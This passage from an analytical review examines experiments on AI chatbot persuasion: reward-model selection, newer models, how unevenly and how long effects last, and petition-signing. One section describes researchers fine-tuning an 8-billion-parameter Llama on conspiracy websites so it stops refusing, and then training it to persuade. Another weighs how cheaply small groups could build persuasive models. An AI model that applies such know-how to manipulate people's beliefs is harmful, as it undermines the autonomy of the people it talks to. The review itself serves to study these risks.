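| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

Selection added an average of 2.3 points for the two Llama models. Imitation added about 0.3, which could be chance. Imitation may have added less because people's opinions can also change a lot when they are easy to persuade or their second rating happens to be high, so a model that copies those conversations copies some ordinary replies along with the good ones. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it could compare them with successful ones.

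The small Llama gained the most from selection, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also became more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter Llama without persuasion training, although the larger model took about 50 times as much compute to build.

The commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average (interval 0.2 to 1.1). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which means a smaller $\sigma$ in the formula. They also expect a better system could gain more. Theirs chose only between replies that followed the same instruction, such as telling stories or listing facts, and could not switch to an instruction that suited the conversation better.

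A greater number of claims explains only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points of extra persuasion. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, and the study estimated 0.30 points per claim. The reward model must have been selecting for something else as well, perhaps better arguments or better timing.

### The most persuasive combination

A campaign would combine these methods by giving the most persuasive model the best instruction and adding selection and personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations they tried had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The averages across all conversations were 9.4 and 15.2 points, respectively.

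The best result among many combinations probably reflects some luck, so it overstates the effect that combination would have if tested again. To limit this problem, the researchers trained a statistical model on part of the data and used it to predict how persuasive each combination would be in the rest. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those participants' opinions had changed. Because the predictions came from other people's conversations, chance changes in these participants' opinions could not affect which conversations were picked.

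The figure is imprecise because it comes from so few conversations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for the first rating, chance alone gives an interval of about 14 to 18 points.

The estimate fits the separate results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o with selection had an effect of 12.7 points, averaged over all eight instructions. In the same experiment, the instruction to concentrate on facts did about 3 points better than the average instruction, which brings the total to 15.7 points. Personal data added less than half a point on average across the whole study. The methods' effects seem to add up without strengthening one another much, so the best combination had less than twice the average effect.

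The figure is a maximum only among the models and methods in the study, which ended in May 2025. A newer model or a better reward model could produce a higher one.

### Newer models

The experiments with debaters and canvassers ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included newer models, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the models at full speed had an average effect of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The models had no special persuasion training, only an instruction to focus on facts. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, so the researchers chose it for a later experiment on charitable giving.

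The *Science* study's average of 9.4 points includes very small models and several instructions that worked badly. A fairer comparison for the 13.9 points is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the instruction to concentrate on facts. Its average effect was 11.8 points, and adding the 3-point advantage of that instruction gives almost 15, which is higher than 13.9.

By this rough comparison, the newer models were no more persuasive than a good model from a year earlier. The comparison is inconclusive because the 2026 experiments used only ten issues, which the debaters had chosen, and their average includes a version of GPT-4o.

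In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, three of the newer models raised belief by 4 to 11 points more than the standard GPT-4o did. Costello and colleagues tested the newer models in a separate experiment, and those models wrote more, but it is hard to attribute a gap of up to 11 points to those two differences alone. Newer models may have improved more at arguing for doubtful theories than at arguing about ordinary policies, for which older models could already produce many arguments.

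*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small model's persuasiveness changes over several stages of training. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that someone else had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments that Anthropic had collected. Finally, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed readers' ratings more.

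The team randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. One group read neutral texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. The other four groups read texts tailored to each reader's profile, written by GPT-4 or by the Llama model after one of its three stages of training. Opinions moved 0.30 standard deviations further in response to the model with persuasion training than to the model with only conspiracy training. The final stage added 0.03, which could be chance.

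This seems to contradict the *Science* study, where training on persuasive examples barely helped. The difference may be that the model in that study could already hold a competent conversation before that training, while a model just trained on conspiracy websites may be bad at writing a short argument about statehood. The persuasive examples would have taught it how, and the gain would then be another case of a model learning to complete the task.

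There are two other reasons to be careful with this result. First, GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than the neutral ones, even though GPT-4 was told to persuade and given a profile of the reader. Nearly every larger experiment has found that models can persuade people, so something about these texts or measurements may be unusual. Second, a supplementary analysis in the paper doesn't match the main result. It gives GPT-4 a clear advantage over the neutral texts at low, medium and high starting levels of agreement, even though average opinions in the two groups changed by the same amount.

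The team did not preregister the study, and measured opinions only immediately after people read the texts. It also reused the previous stage's arguments in the final stage of training, so new arguments might have produced a larger gain. The study is better evidence that a small team can carry out such training than of how much the training increases persuasion.

### Gradual progress and more attempts

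The scaling results make it unlikely that a larger model will suddenly become overwhelmingly persuasive through size alone. On the trend in the *Science* study, even a hundredfold increase in compute raises the average effect by less than a third. Researchers who test new models regularly should be able to anticipate such gains. A surprise is more likely to come from post-training, which can change a model's persuasiveness within months without changing its size.

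A modest rise in the average effect can bring a proportionally larger rise in the number of extreme effects. If individual effects followed a bell curve with an average of 10.6 points and a standard deviation of 15, about 4 people in a thousand would move more than 50 points. If the average rose by 30 percent, to 13.8, and the spread stayed the same, about 8 in a thousand would, nearly twice as many. The standard deviation here is invented, and a different shape of curve would give a different answer.

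Cheap training makes rare, large effects more likely because more people can try to produce them. If each group that tries has a 1 percent chance of finding an unusually effective way to persuade people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent with five groups and 87 percent with 200. This assumes that the groups work independently. If they all download the same model and train it on the same data, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance will be much lower.

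The *Science* study gives some support to the worry about small groups. The persuading model in its best small system had 8 billion parameters and could run on a laptop. But the system also relied on a reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. A group that wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to build its reward model from an open model, and the study did not test how well that works.

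Such a group would also need data. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations in which people rated their opinions before and after, and paying for these costs far more than downloading a model. Most transcripts from the 2026 experiments have been withheld, partly because they could help others train persuasive models. A company that already talks to many people could collect its own data, especially if it can see what they buy or sign after a conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues relied on arguments that another organization had collected, but those were static texts, not conversations.

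A small group may have little reason to retrain an open model, because the result would persuade about as well as an ordinary commercial model from 2024 and worse than the best commercial models since. The main advantage of an open model is that no company can refuse a request, watch how people use it, or close an account. This matters most for uses that developers try to block, such as promoting conspiracy theories, which GPT-5.2 mostly would not do. But as long as some of the most persuasive commercial models comply, a group that wants to mislead people can use one of them instead.

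In their paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues describe how power could go to those who can most easily obtain the most capable systems, such as large companies, political campaigns and governments. Even if everyone had equal access, developers would decide which positions their models argue for. Developers also control post-training, which made more difference in the *Science* study than any realistic increase in model size. To make a model more persuasive, a developer could post-train it using records of millions of conversations, many more than any of these researchers had.

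## How unevenly the effects are spread among people

The estimate that a slightly more persuasive model would nearly double the number of people who move more than 50 points assumes that the effects on individuals have a standard deviation of 15 points. That figure is invented, and the real one is hard to measure because nobody gives a final rating both with and without the conversation.

### The same results from different effects

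Suppose four people in a control group give final ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and four people who talked to a model give 30, 50, 70 and 90. The average effect is 10 points. The conversation may have moved everyone up by 10. Or it may have moved the person who would otherwise have said 20 up to 90, and moved the other three down by 10 each, from 40 to 30, from 60 to 50 and from 80 to 70. The experiment would produce the same eight ratings, and so the same average effect, in both cases.

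A randomized experiment shows what ratings people give with and without the conversation, but not how to pair each person's rating with the one they would have given in the other group. Even with a million participants, we would know both sets of ratings almost perfectly but not how to pair them. Initial ratings narrow the possibilities, since a person who started at 80 would probably have stayed near 80 without the conversation. But they don't determine the pairing, because two people who both start at 80 can respond quite differently.

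### A minimum for the spread

The two sets of ratings do set limits on how much the effects vary. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of final ratings among people who had the conversation, $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation in the control group, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two ratings that the same person would give. Then the standard deviation of the individual effects is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}\;\ge\;|\sigma_1-\sigma_0|$$

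The experiment measures every quantity in this formula except the correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1, its maximum, the expression under the root becomes $(\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2$, so the standard deviation of the effects must be at least the gap between the two groups' standard deviations. If $\rho$ is −1, its minimum, the standard deviation of the effects is the sum of the two. In the example with four people, the two groups have the same spread, so the lower limit is zero. The effects could therefore be equal, but they don't have to be, since the second pairing gives unequal effects from the same outcomes.

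The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which compared a dialogue about a conspiracy theory, a single message and a control conversation, provides real data for a rough estimate of how much ratings varied within each group. The squared standard error of a difference between two groups is approximately the sum of each group's variance divided by its size, so the three comparisons among the three groups are enough to estimate the three variances. After adjustment for the first rating, the standard deviation is about 23 points for the dialogue, 21 for the single message and 10 for the control group. These figures are approximate, partly because two of the standard errors come from an analysis that added back the people who dropped out. The adjustment subtracts the same amount from both of a person's possible ratings, so it does not change the effect.

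The gap between 23 and 10 means that the effects of the dialogue had a standard deviation of at least 13 points, about as large as the average effect of 13.1, so the dialogue did not lower everyone's belief by the same 13 points. The standard deviation could be as high as 33 points, but it is roughly 20 if the size of the effect is unrelated to how a person's rating would have changed without the dialogue.

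Participants' explanations also suggest that the effects were uneven. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people whose rating had fallen what they found persuasive, and asked those whose rating had stayed the same or risen why they were not persuaded. Excluding the condition without facts, the researchers coded 584 answers from the first group and 474 from the second, so about 45 percent did not lower their rating. The average fall across the remaining conditions was about 11.5 points, so those who lowered their rating must have done so by about 21 points on average. Some of that is drift, but the control group in the second experiment fell by only 1.4 points.

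Very different distributions of effects can have the same average and standard deviation, so a large standard deviation isn't enough to show a long tail. Suppose a quarter of people move 48 points and the rest move 1.5. The average is about 13 points and the standard deviation about 20, and nobody moves more than 50 points. If the effects instead follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, about 3 people in 100 move more than 50 points, and about a quarter move the wrong way.

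The variation may also come more from the conversations than from the people. A model may happen to find the right rebuttal for one believer and miss it for another, and on a different day the outcomes could be reversed. This would not change the number of large effects, but it would make it harder for a campaign to predict who will be persuaded.

### People who cross the midpoint

Counting the people who end up on the other side of a threshold gives a second minimum. In the first of their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that 27.4 percent of the people who discussed their conspiracy theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. This difference of 25 percentage points equals the share of people the conversation brought below the midpoint, minus the share it kept above the midpoint who would otherwise have dropped below.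 The second share can't be negative, so the conversation brought at least 25 in 100 people below the midpoint.

Everyone the conversation moved below the threshold is among the 27.4 percent who ended there, so the true share lies between 25.0 and 27.4 percent. This range is narrow because almost no one in the control group crossed. Ordinary sampling error, about 4 percentage points in either direction, adds more uncertainty.

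The replication in *Just the Facts* gives similar figures. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23.1 percent ended below it after a dialogue (75 of 324) and 1.5 percent after a control conversation (3 of 197), so the dialogue caused between 21.6 and 23.1 percent to cross the midpoint. The single message caused at least 15.3 percent to cross. By this measure the message had 71 percent of the dialogue's effect, compared with 79 percent when measured by the average effect. Conversation may help most with people who change their minds outright, but the evidence for this is weak because the 6.3 percentage point difference between dialogue and message has a margin of error of about 6.

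Counting the people who cross a threshold doesn't measure how far each person moved. A drop from 51 to 49 counts, but a drop from 100 to 51 does not. Researchers could learn more by repeating the subtraction at a lower threshold, such as 25, to find how many people ended up close to rejecting the theory.

In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, a larger share of people switched sides on policy issues. Among participants who at first opposed the position their partner would argue for, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. After talking to a human, 24 to 34 percent did, depending on the type of persuader. The AI's lead was 16.5 percentage points (95 percent interval 12.9 to 20.1).

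The 48 percent includes some opponents who would have drifted to the other side anyway, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect. The conspiracy experiments found very little drift, but they can't be used to estimate it here, because believers there started at about 80 out of 100, far from the midpoint, while an opponent of a policy may start at 45. Comparing the AI with human persuaders removes the drift. By the same reasoning as before, at least 16.5 in 100 opponents would support the position after talking to an AI but not after talking to a person. The true share could be higher, because a person might have won over some opponents whom the AI would not.

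This many conversions can occur without anyone moving very far. If opponents were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and each moved up by 24 points, 48 percent of them would cross the midpoint. A 24-point shift is large for a fifteen-minute conversation, but much smaller than a move from complete rejection to complete agreement.

### Choosing the most responsive people

If effects vary this much, a campaign that could identify the most responsive people beforehand would have a much larger average effect per conversation. Costello and colleagues tested how well ordinary survey answers identify these people. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants by traits such as age or trust in AI, looking for splits where the gap between the treatment and control groups differs from one side to the other. It averages the results of many thousands of attempts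 to estimate the average effect for each combination of traits.

The estimates ranged from 6.6 points for the least responsive combination to 20.5 for the most responsive, so every group moved, but none enormously. The overall averages in the two experiments were 16.8 and 12.3 points, or about 14 when weighted by the number of participants. A campaign that talked only to the most responsive combination would get about 1.5 times the weighted average effect, or 1.7 times the lower of the two averages.

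In practice the gain would be smaller. The 20.5 is the estimate at the very top of the range, where there may be few people, and a campaign targeting the most responsive quarter would also include people with lower estimates. The highest of many uncertain estimates also tends to be too high.

These traits explain only a small part of the variation between people. If participants' estimated effects were spread evenly between 6.6 and 20.5 points, their standard deviation would be 4 points. In the later experiment, which followed nearly the same procedure, the standard deviation of individual effects was at least 13 points and perhaps 20. The traits would therefore account for at most a tenth of the variance, and possibly only 4 percent.

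Perfect prediction would help much more. If the effects followed a bell curve with an average of 13 points and a standard deviation of 20, the most responsive tenth of people would move by about 48 points, nearly four times the average. Nobody knows how much of that gap better data could close, because it depends on whether the same people respond strongly each time. Researchers could test this by having each participant discuss several unrelated issues and checking whether those who moved furthest on one also moved furthest on the next. If they did, a record of someone's past conversations would let a company predict that person's response much better than age or party would.

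### Traits that predict a larger effect

Most individual traits are modestly related to the size of the effect in the conspiracy experiments. The table combines results from both papers. Its first two rows compare people one standard deviation below and above the average on each trait, and the higher figures were calculated from the reported slopes.

| Trait | Less responsive group | Their effect (points) | More responsive group | Their effect (points) |
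|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in generative AI | Low trust | 10.7 | High trust | about 17.5 |
| Willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence | Less willing | 12.2 | More willing | about 19.6 |
| Importance of the theory to the person's worldview | Very or extremely important | 9.8 | Less important | 14.7 |

The trust result is the most secure, because Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found no sign that the relationship differed between the experiments. The second row comes from a questionnaire completed about 12 days after the conversation. People who had changed their minds may have been more inclined to describe themselves as open-minded, although the persuaded and control groups scored about the same on average. The difference in the third row could be due to chance (P = 0.11), but importance did reduce the effect in the 2024 data.

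In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the quarter of participants whose friends and family most supported the theory still lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than the control group did. This effect seemed smaller than average, but the overall relationship between social support and the size of the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. People who said they had already heard many arguments against the theory responded about as much as everyone else, but those who had found such arguments weak responded somewhat less.

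Searching many traits also produces false positives. In that experiment, the effect was 8.3 points larger among women than among men, a gap that would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The difference did not appear in the other experiment in the same paper or in either of the 2024 experiments. A campaign that had run only that experiment might have aimed its chatbot at women and gained nothing from it.

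Estimates for the most committed believers depend heavily on the method. Among people who called their theory extremely important, one of the 2024 analyses estimated an effect of 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The causal forest gave a median of 9.7 for this group, with estimates for different combinations of traits between 4.5 and 17.7. The 4.5 falls outside the overall range given above, probably because only the second 2024 experiment asked about importance and the researchers analyzed it separately. Causal forests tend to pull estimates for small groups toward the overall average, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods. Both results suggest that committed believers do change their beliefs, but less than others do.

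Some of the apparent variation between people comes from differences in what they believe, so a person who seems immune to persuasion may just have picked a theory that is hard to rebut. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate how plausible each participant's conspiracy theory was. Belief in the least plausible theories, which about 30 percent of participants held, fell by 16.3 points. For theories in the second most plausible category, a mixture of true and harmless ones, the estimated fall was 5.5 points and could have been due to chance. A few participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and their belief did not detectably fall.

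### Responsiveness and room to move

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, to make 49 groups. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The overall lead was about 6 points, so the largest was again about one and a half times the average. Each lead is the AI's effect minus the human persuaders' effect, so a group could show a small lead either because its members resist both or because both persuade them easily.

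Of the 14 traits, only knowledge of the issue and the first rating clearly predicted the size of the lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th, so knowing more protected people only slightly against the AI's advantage. The lead varied much more with the first rating, from 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement to 3.7 at the 75th.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that part of this difference may arise because people who already agreed had less room to move. Suppose a conversation moves everyone a fifth of the way to complete agreement. On a 100-point scale, a person who starts at 25 moves 15 points, and a person who starts at 80 moves 4. Measured in points, the first person looks almost four times as responsive, although both moved the same fraction of the way. This may also explain the larger effect among opponents in the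 *Science* study.

Each effect can also be measured as a share of the distance a person could move. In the conspiracy experiments, people were moving down from about 80, so even the most certain believers had plenty of room. The average effect was 13.1 points, or about a sixth of a typical believer's initial belief. If everyone gave up the same sixth, the effect should grow by about 2.4 points for each standard deviation of initial belief. Costello and colleagues instead estimated that it shrank by 0.9 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.8 to a rise of 2.0. The most certain believers therefore probably gave up a somewhat smaller share of their belief than the less certain, a difference that the effects in points would not have shown.

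The distinction matters to a campaign because the people who move furthest are often not the ones who switch sides. If everyone moves a fifth of the way toward full agreement on a 100-point scale, an opponent who starts at 10 gains 18 points and still opposes the policy at 28. One who starts at 45 gains only 11 points but now supports it at 56. A campaign that wanted votes would choose the second person, even though the first shifted more.

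### Effects beyond the end of the scale

All these figures come from scales that run from 0 to 100, so no measured effect can exceed 100 points, but the consequences of a changed belief have no such limit. For example, two people may both move 70 points, from 20 to 90, on whether a medicine is dangerous. One mentions it at dinner, and the other stops taking the medicine and persuades a sick relative to do the same.

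The rating scale records even less change for people who start near the top. If someone already rates a theory at 100 and then quits a job to campaign for it after weeks of talking to a chatbot, their rating stays the same. The debunking experiments would also miss this kind of change because they measured decreases in belief.

This limits what we can learn from the evidence about tail effects. If one person's changed belief could cause more harm than all the others combined, researchers would have to record the harm itself, because neither the average nor the standard deviation of the ratings measures it.

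### Reactions too rare to appear

Recording the harm would not be enough if it is rare. Suppose a reaction happens to each person with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing nothing, by the usual standard:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

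The *Science* study had 42,357 participants. Even if none of them had a severe reaction, such as a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 14,000. Among 1.2 billion users of a chatbot, that would be about 85,000 people.

The figure of 85,000 is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true number could be zero, and the study contains no evidence that it is close to 85,000. The calculation shows only that one of the largest experiments on persuasion could not have ruled out a number that high. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million participants with no cases among them.

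Even the bound relies on generous assumptions. One is that no cases occurred, although researchers surveying policy opinions would probably not find out if a participant became seriously ill a week later. Some of the 42,357 people only read a message or had no persuasive conversation, so the bound should be slightly higher. The most important assumption is that paid participants who talk to a model for nine minutes are like the people who use one for hours every night. Those most at risk may rarely sign up for surveys, and a reaction that takes months to develop could not appear in a short experiment of any size.

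Reactions that also happen without chatbots are even harder to study, because researchers have to compare how often they occur with and without chatbot conversations. If 1 person in 10,000 would have a psychotic episode during the study period anyway, and the conversations doubled that rate, an experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Each group would be more than five times the size of the whole *Science* study.

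Developers can observe far more people than researchers can in an experiment. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method could change the numbers considerably. Even a tiny percentage can be a very large number of people, since 0.07 percent of 1.2 billion is 840,000. The figures do not measure how many of these people the chatbot harmed, because OpenAI did not randomly assign anyone to use ChatGPT. Many people with these symptoms would have had them anyway and may have turned to the chatbot because of them. The conversations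 also were not attempts at persuasion, so they are weak evidence of what a model instructed to change someone's mind would do.

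## Whether the effect lasts and whether people act on it

Nearly all the effects described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation. For a conversation to matter outside a survey, the person has to act on the new opinion before it fades. Researchers have tested whether opinions last by questioning participants again weeks or months later, and whether people act on them by asking participants to sign petitions, give away money or choose a product.

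### What remains after weeks or months

The table compares the follow-ups. Effects are in points on 0–100 scales, relative to a control group.

| Conversation | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share retained | People who did not return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable change | About all | 14% |
| AI on policy issues, *Science* study | 1 month | About 9 | 3 to 4 | 36–42% | Left out of the comparison |
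| AI on policy issues, 2026 experiments | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% | About 31% |
| Human persuaders, 2026 experiments | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% | About 31% |

Costello and colleagues recontacted the participants in their first conspiracy experiment after 10 days and after two months. At two months, average belief differed by only 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation (interval −2.2 to 2.3), so it is unlikely that more than about a seventh of the effect had faded. The effect on theories that nobody had discussed also lasted. Participants' ratings of the ones they had believed beforehand were still 5.3 points lower than in the control group after two months (interval 2.3 to 8.4), compared with about 6 points at first.

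The effects on policy opinions faded much faster. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The 36 percent in the table comes from conversations about ten issues and the 42 percent from conversations about several hundred, so the fading does not seem limited to a few topics.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone who had taken part in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policy issues, 2,782 rated those issues again, most about ten months after the conversation. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects,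 which left them less freedom to pick a favorable analysis.

They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have been real changes of opinion. If a third of the immediate effect was politeness, the real initial change was 8.6 points, and people kept 22 percent of it instead of 14 percent.

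### Why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted longer

Policy opinions had lost most of their shift after one month, while conspiracy beliefs had lost almost none after two, so the different delays can't explain why conspiracy beliefs held up better. The fading of policy opinions must slow down over time, with much of the change gone within weeks and a smaller part lasting far longer. If 60 percent of the remaining effect disappeared every month, an effect of 12.9 points would fall below 0.01 points in ten months. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, and even the lower end of its interval is 0.4. The share of the effect that remained fell from about 39 percent after one month to 14 percent after ten, which amounts to halving roughly every six months. This figure is rough because the two results come from different models, issues and participants.

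The follow-up could also make the effect look more durable than it was if people who had changed their minds were more willing to answer a second survey. Costello and colleagues checked this by assuming that the 14 percent who did not return had gone back to their original belief. Under that assumption, the effect was 12.7 points, about three quarters of the original. For retention to fall to the 40 percent seen on policy issues, the overall effect would have to be 6.7 points, which would require the missing people to have become about 43 points more convinced of their theory. Believers started at about 80 out of 100, so there was no room for such a rise.

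By the same kind of calculation, if everyone who did not return in the 2026 experiments had kept the full 12.9 points, the average effect would be a little over 5 points, or about 41 percent of the original. If they had kept none of it, the average would be 1.3 points. The 14 percent figure could therefore change considerably depending on who returned, but even under the most generous assumption, retention is well below that of conspiracy beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people returned at the same rate whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and that the AI's advantage remained after they adjusted for who was missing.

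A more promising explanation is that a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, while an opinion on a policy weighs many considerations against each other. Someone who learns why a building fell the way it did loses a reason to believe in the plot, and doesn't regain it by forgetting the details of the conversation. But after hearing a dozen arguments for a tax, a person may rate it higher while the arguments are fresh, then lower their rating again as they remember their old worries about it.

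In a related explanation, Costello and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that participants thought hard about the evidence. Psychologists have found that opinions changed this way last longer than opinions changed by superficial cues. By this theory, the AI's influence on policy opinions should have faded faster than the human persuaders' influence, because its long, instant replies gave people less opportunity to examine each argument. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find faster fading. The AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two. The intervals in the table imply that between 3 and 26 percent of the AI's effect remained, and up to 26 percent of the humans' effect.

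Whether an effect lasts may also depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone a chatbot has persuaded to support a tax will soon hear arguments against it in the news or from people they know, while someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked will mostly meet people who agree that it was real. If so, a change lasts when a person's surroundings support it, and changes in conspiracy beliefs are not inherently more durable. Belief in a false theory that a model had promoted should then fade quickly once people heard the usual rebuttals. The 2026 conspiracy experiments could not test this because the researchers corrected every misled participant before the participant left the study.

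A simpler possibility is that rating their theory again after 10 days reminded participants in the conspiracy experiment of the conversation and of their new opinion.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. The same people would talk to the same model about two disputed facts and two policies, with one of each constantly in the news and the other rarely discussed. If the difference between facts and opinions matters, the changes in people's beliefs about both facts should last. If later exposure matters, the changes in their views on the two rarely discussed topics should last.

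### What a fading effect is worth

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a referendum proposal by 12.9 points among the people it talks to. If the conversations take place the night before the vote, nearly the full effect remains on the day. If about 39 percent of the effect remains after a month, conversations a month before the vote raise support on the day by 5 points. At the rate in the 2026 follow-up, conversations ten months before raise it by 1.9 points. A campaign would need to reach between two and three people a month ahead, or about seven people ten months ahead, to match the effect of reaching one person the night before.

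Campaigns that rely on human canvassers have to spread their work over months because they have a limited number of canvassers. A campaign with a chatbot could hold most of its conversations in the last few days before the election, so almost none of the effect would fade before people voted. It could only reach as many voters as were willing to talk to the chatbot that week. The timing would hardly matter for a factual belief that does not fade.

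A campaign could also talk to the same people repeatedly. Suppose each conversation adds $E$ points and a share $r$ of the accumulated effect remains when the next one takes place. Immediately after the $n$th conversation, the effect is

$$E\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1}) = E\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With one conversation a month, $E=9$ and $r=0.4$, the effect is 9 points after the first conversation, 12.6 after the second and 14 after the third, and it never exceeds 15. Monthly conversations would mostly maintain the effect. With daily conversations, the same rate of fading gives an $r$ of about 0.97, and the formula predicts an impossible shift of about 300 points on a 100-point scale. So at some frequency, each further conversation must add less than the one before. Single-conversation experiments don't show whether this starts when the total reaches 15 points or 60.

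The gains from repeated conversations could shrink as early as the second one, which may repeat the arguments of the first and only restore what has faded. People may also grow warier, like the quiz takers who followed Claude less from one question to the next. But a model that remembers which arguments worked on a person could get better at persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research. Their participants held about four conversations each, but on a different issue each time within any one experiment, so these don't show how much a second conversation on the same issue adds.

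### From opinion to petition

Whether the effect fades matters much less if people act during the conversation or right after it. The easiest way to study action is to ask people what they intend to do. In the second of their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed their conspiracy theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance, and few had intended to go beforehand.

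*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to take a real action, because stating an intention takes little effort. It reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked for about seven minutes, either to a model that tried to get them to sign a petition or to one that discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions came from existing organizations and covered subjects like nuclear weapons, facial recognition, the welfare of pigs, and voting reform.

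Afterwards, participants could sign by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive messages from the organization. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Some participants could also give away part of a bonus of 50 pence to £4, or click a button up to 100 times to raise 3 pence a click for the organization.

| What people did | Effect of the conversation |
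|---|---|
| **First experiment, September 2025** | |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Left the money raised with the organization instead of moving it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Donated from their bonus | +4.9 percent of the bonus, about 8 pence |
| Clicked to raise money | +2.3 clicks out of 100 |
| **Second experiment, March 2026** | |
| Signed the petition | +19.7 percentage points |
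| Gave their charity money to the organization instead of another charity | +6.1 percentage points |

The effect on clicking came partly from a single petition, on child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it. The other effects were fairly consistent across petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petitions. They found that their own effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, though the earlier studies varied widely.

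In the first experiment, persuasion had a larger effect on acts that took only a minute than on those that required money or more effort. This may only be because the models were instructed to get the petition signed, not to make people click or donate. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that persuasion weakens as acts require more of people.

### Opinions and actions respond to different things

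Measuring opinions is enough to identify dangerous models and instructions if the conversations that change minds also get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing conditions. In the first experiment, which had 15 combinations of a model and a type of conversation, the combinations that raised support for the petition most did not produce more signatures (correlation 0.05). In the second, across eight sets of instructions, the correlation was 0.18, which could also be chance.

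These correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 15 conditions, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight it reaches almost 0.8. Errors in estimating each condition's effect also push a correlation toward zero. The experiments found no sign of a relationship, but they can't rule out a fairly strong one.

The comparison between instructions is better evidence, because one method did well on opinions and badly on actions. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions in the *Science* study and among the best in this one. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it produced about as many signatures as they did. In the second, it was the least effective of the eight methods at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage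 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act had an effect of 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments had an effect of 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the methods worked best, at 23.7 points.

Conditions in which participants reported learning more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But the correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and could be due to chance.

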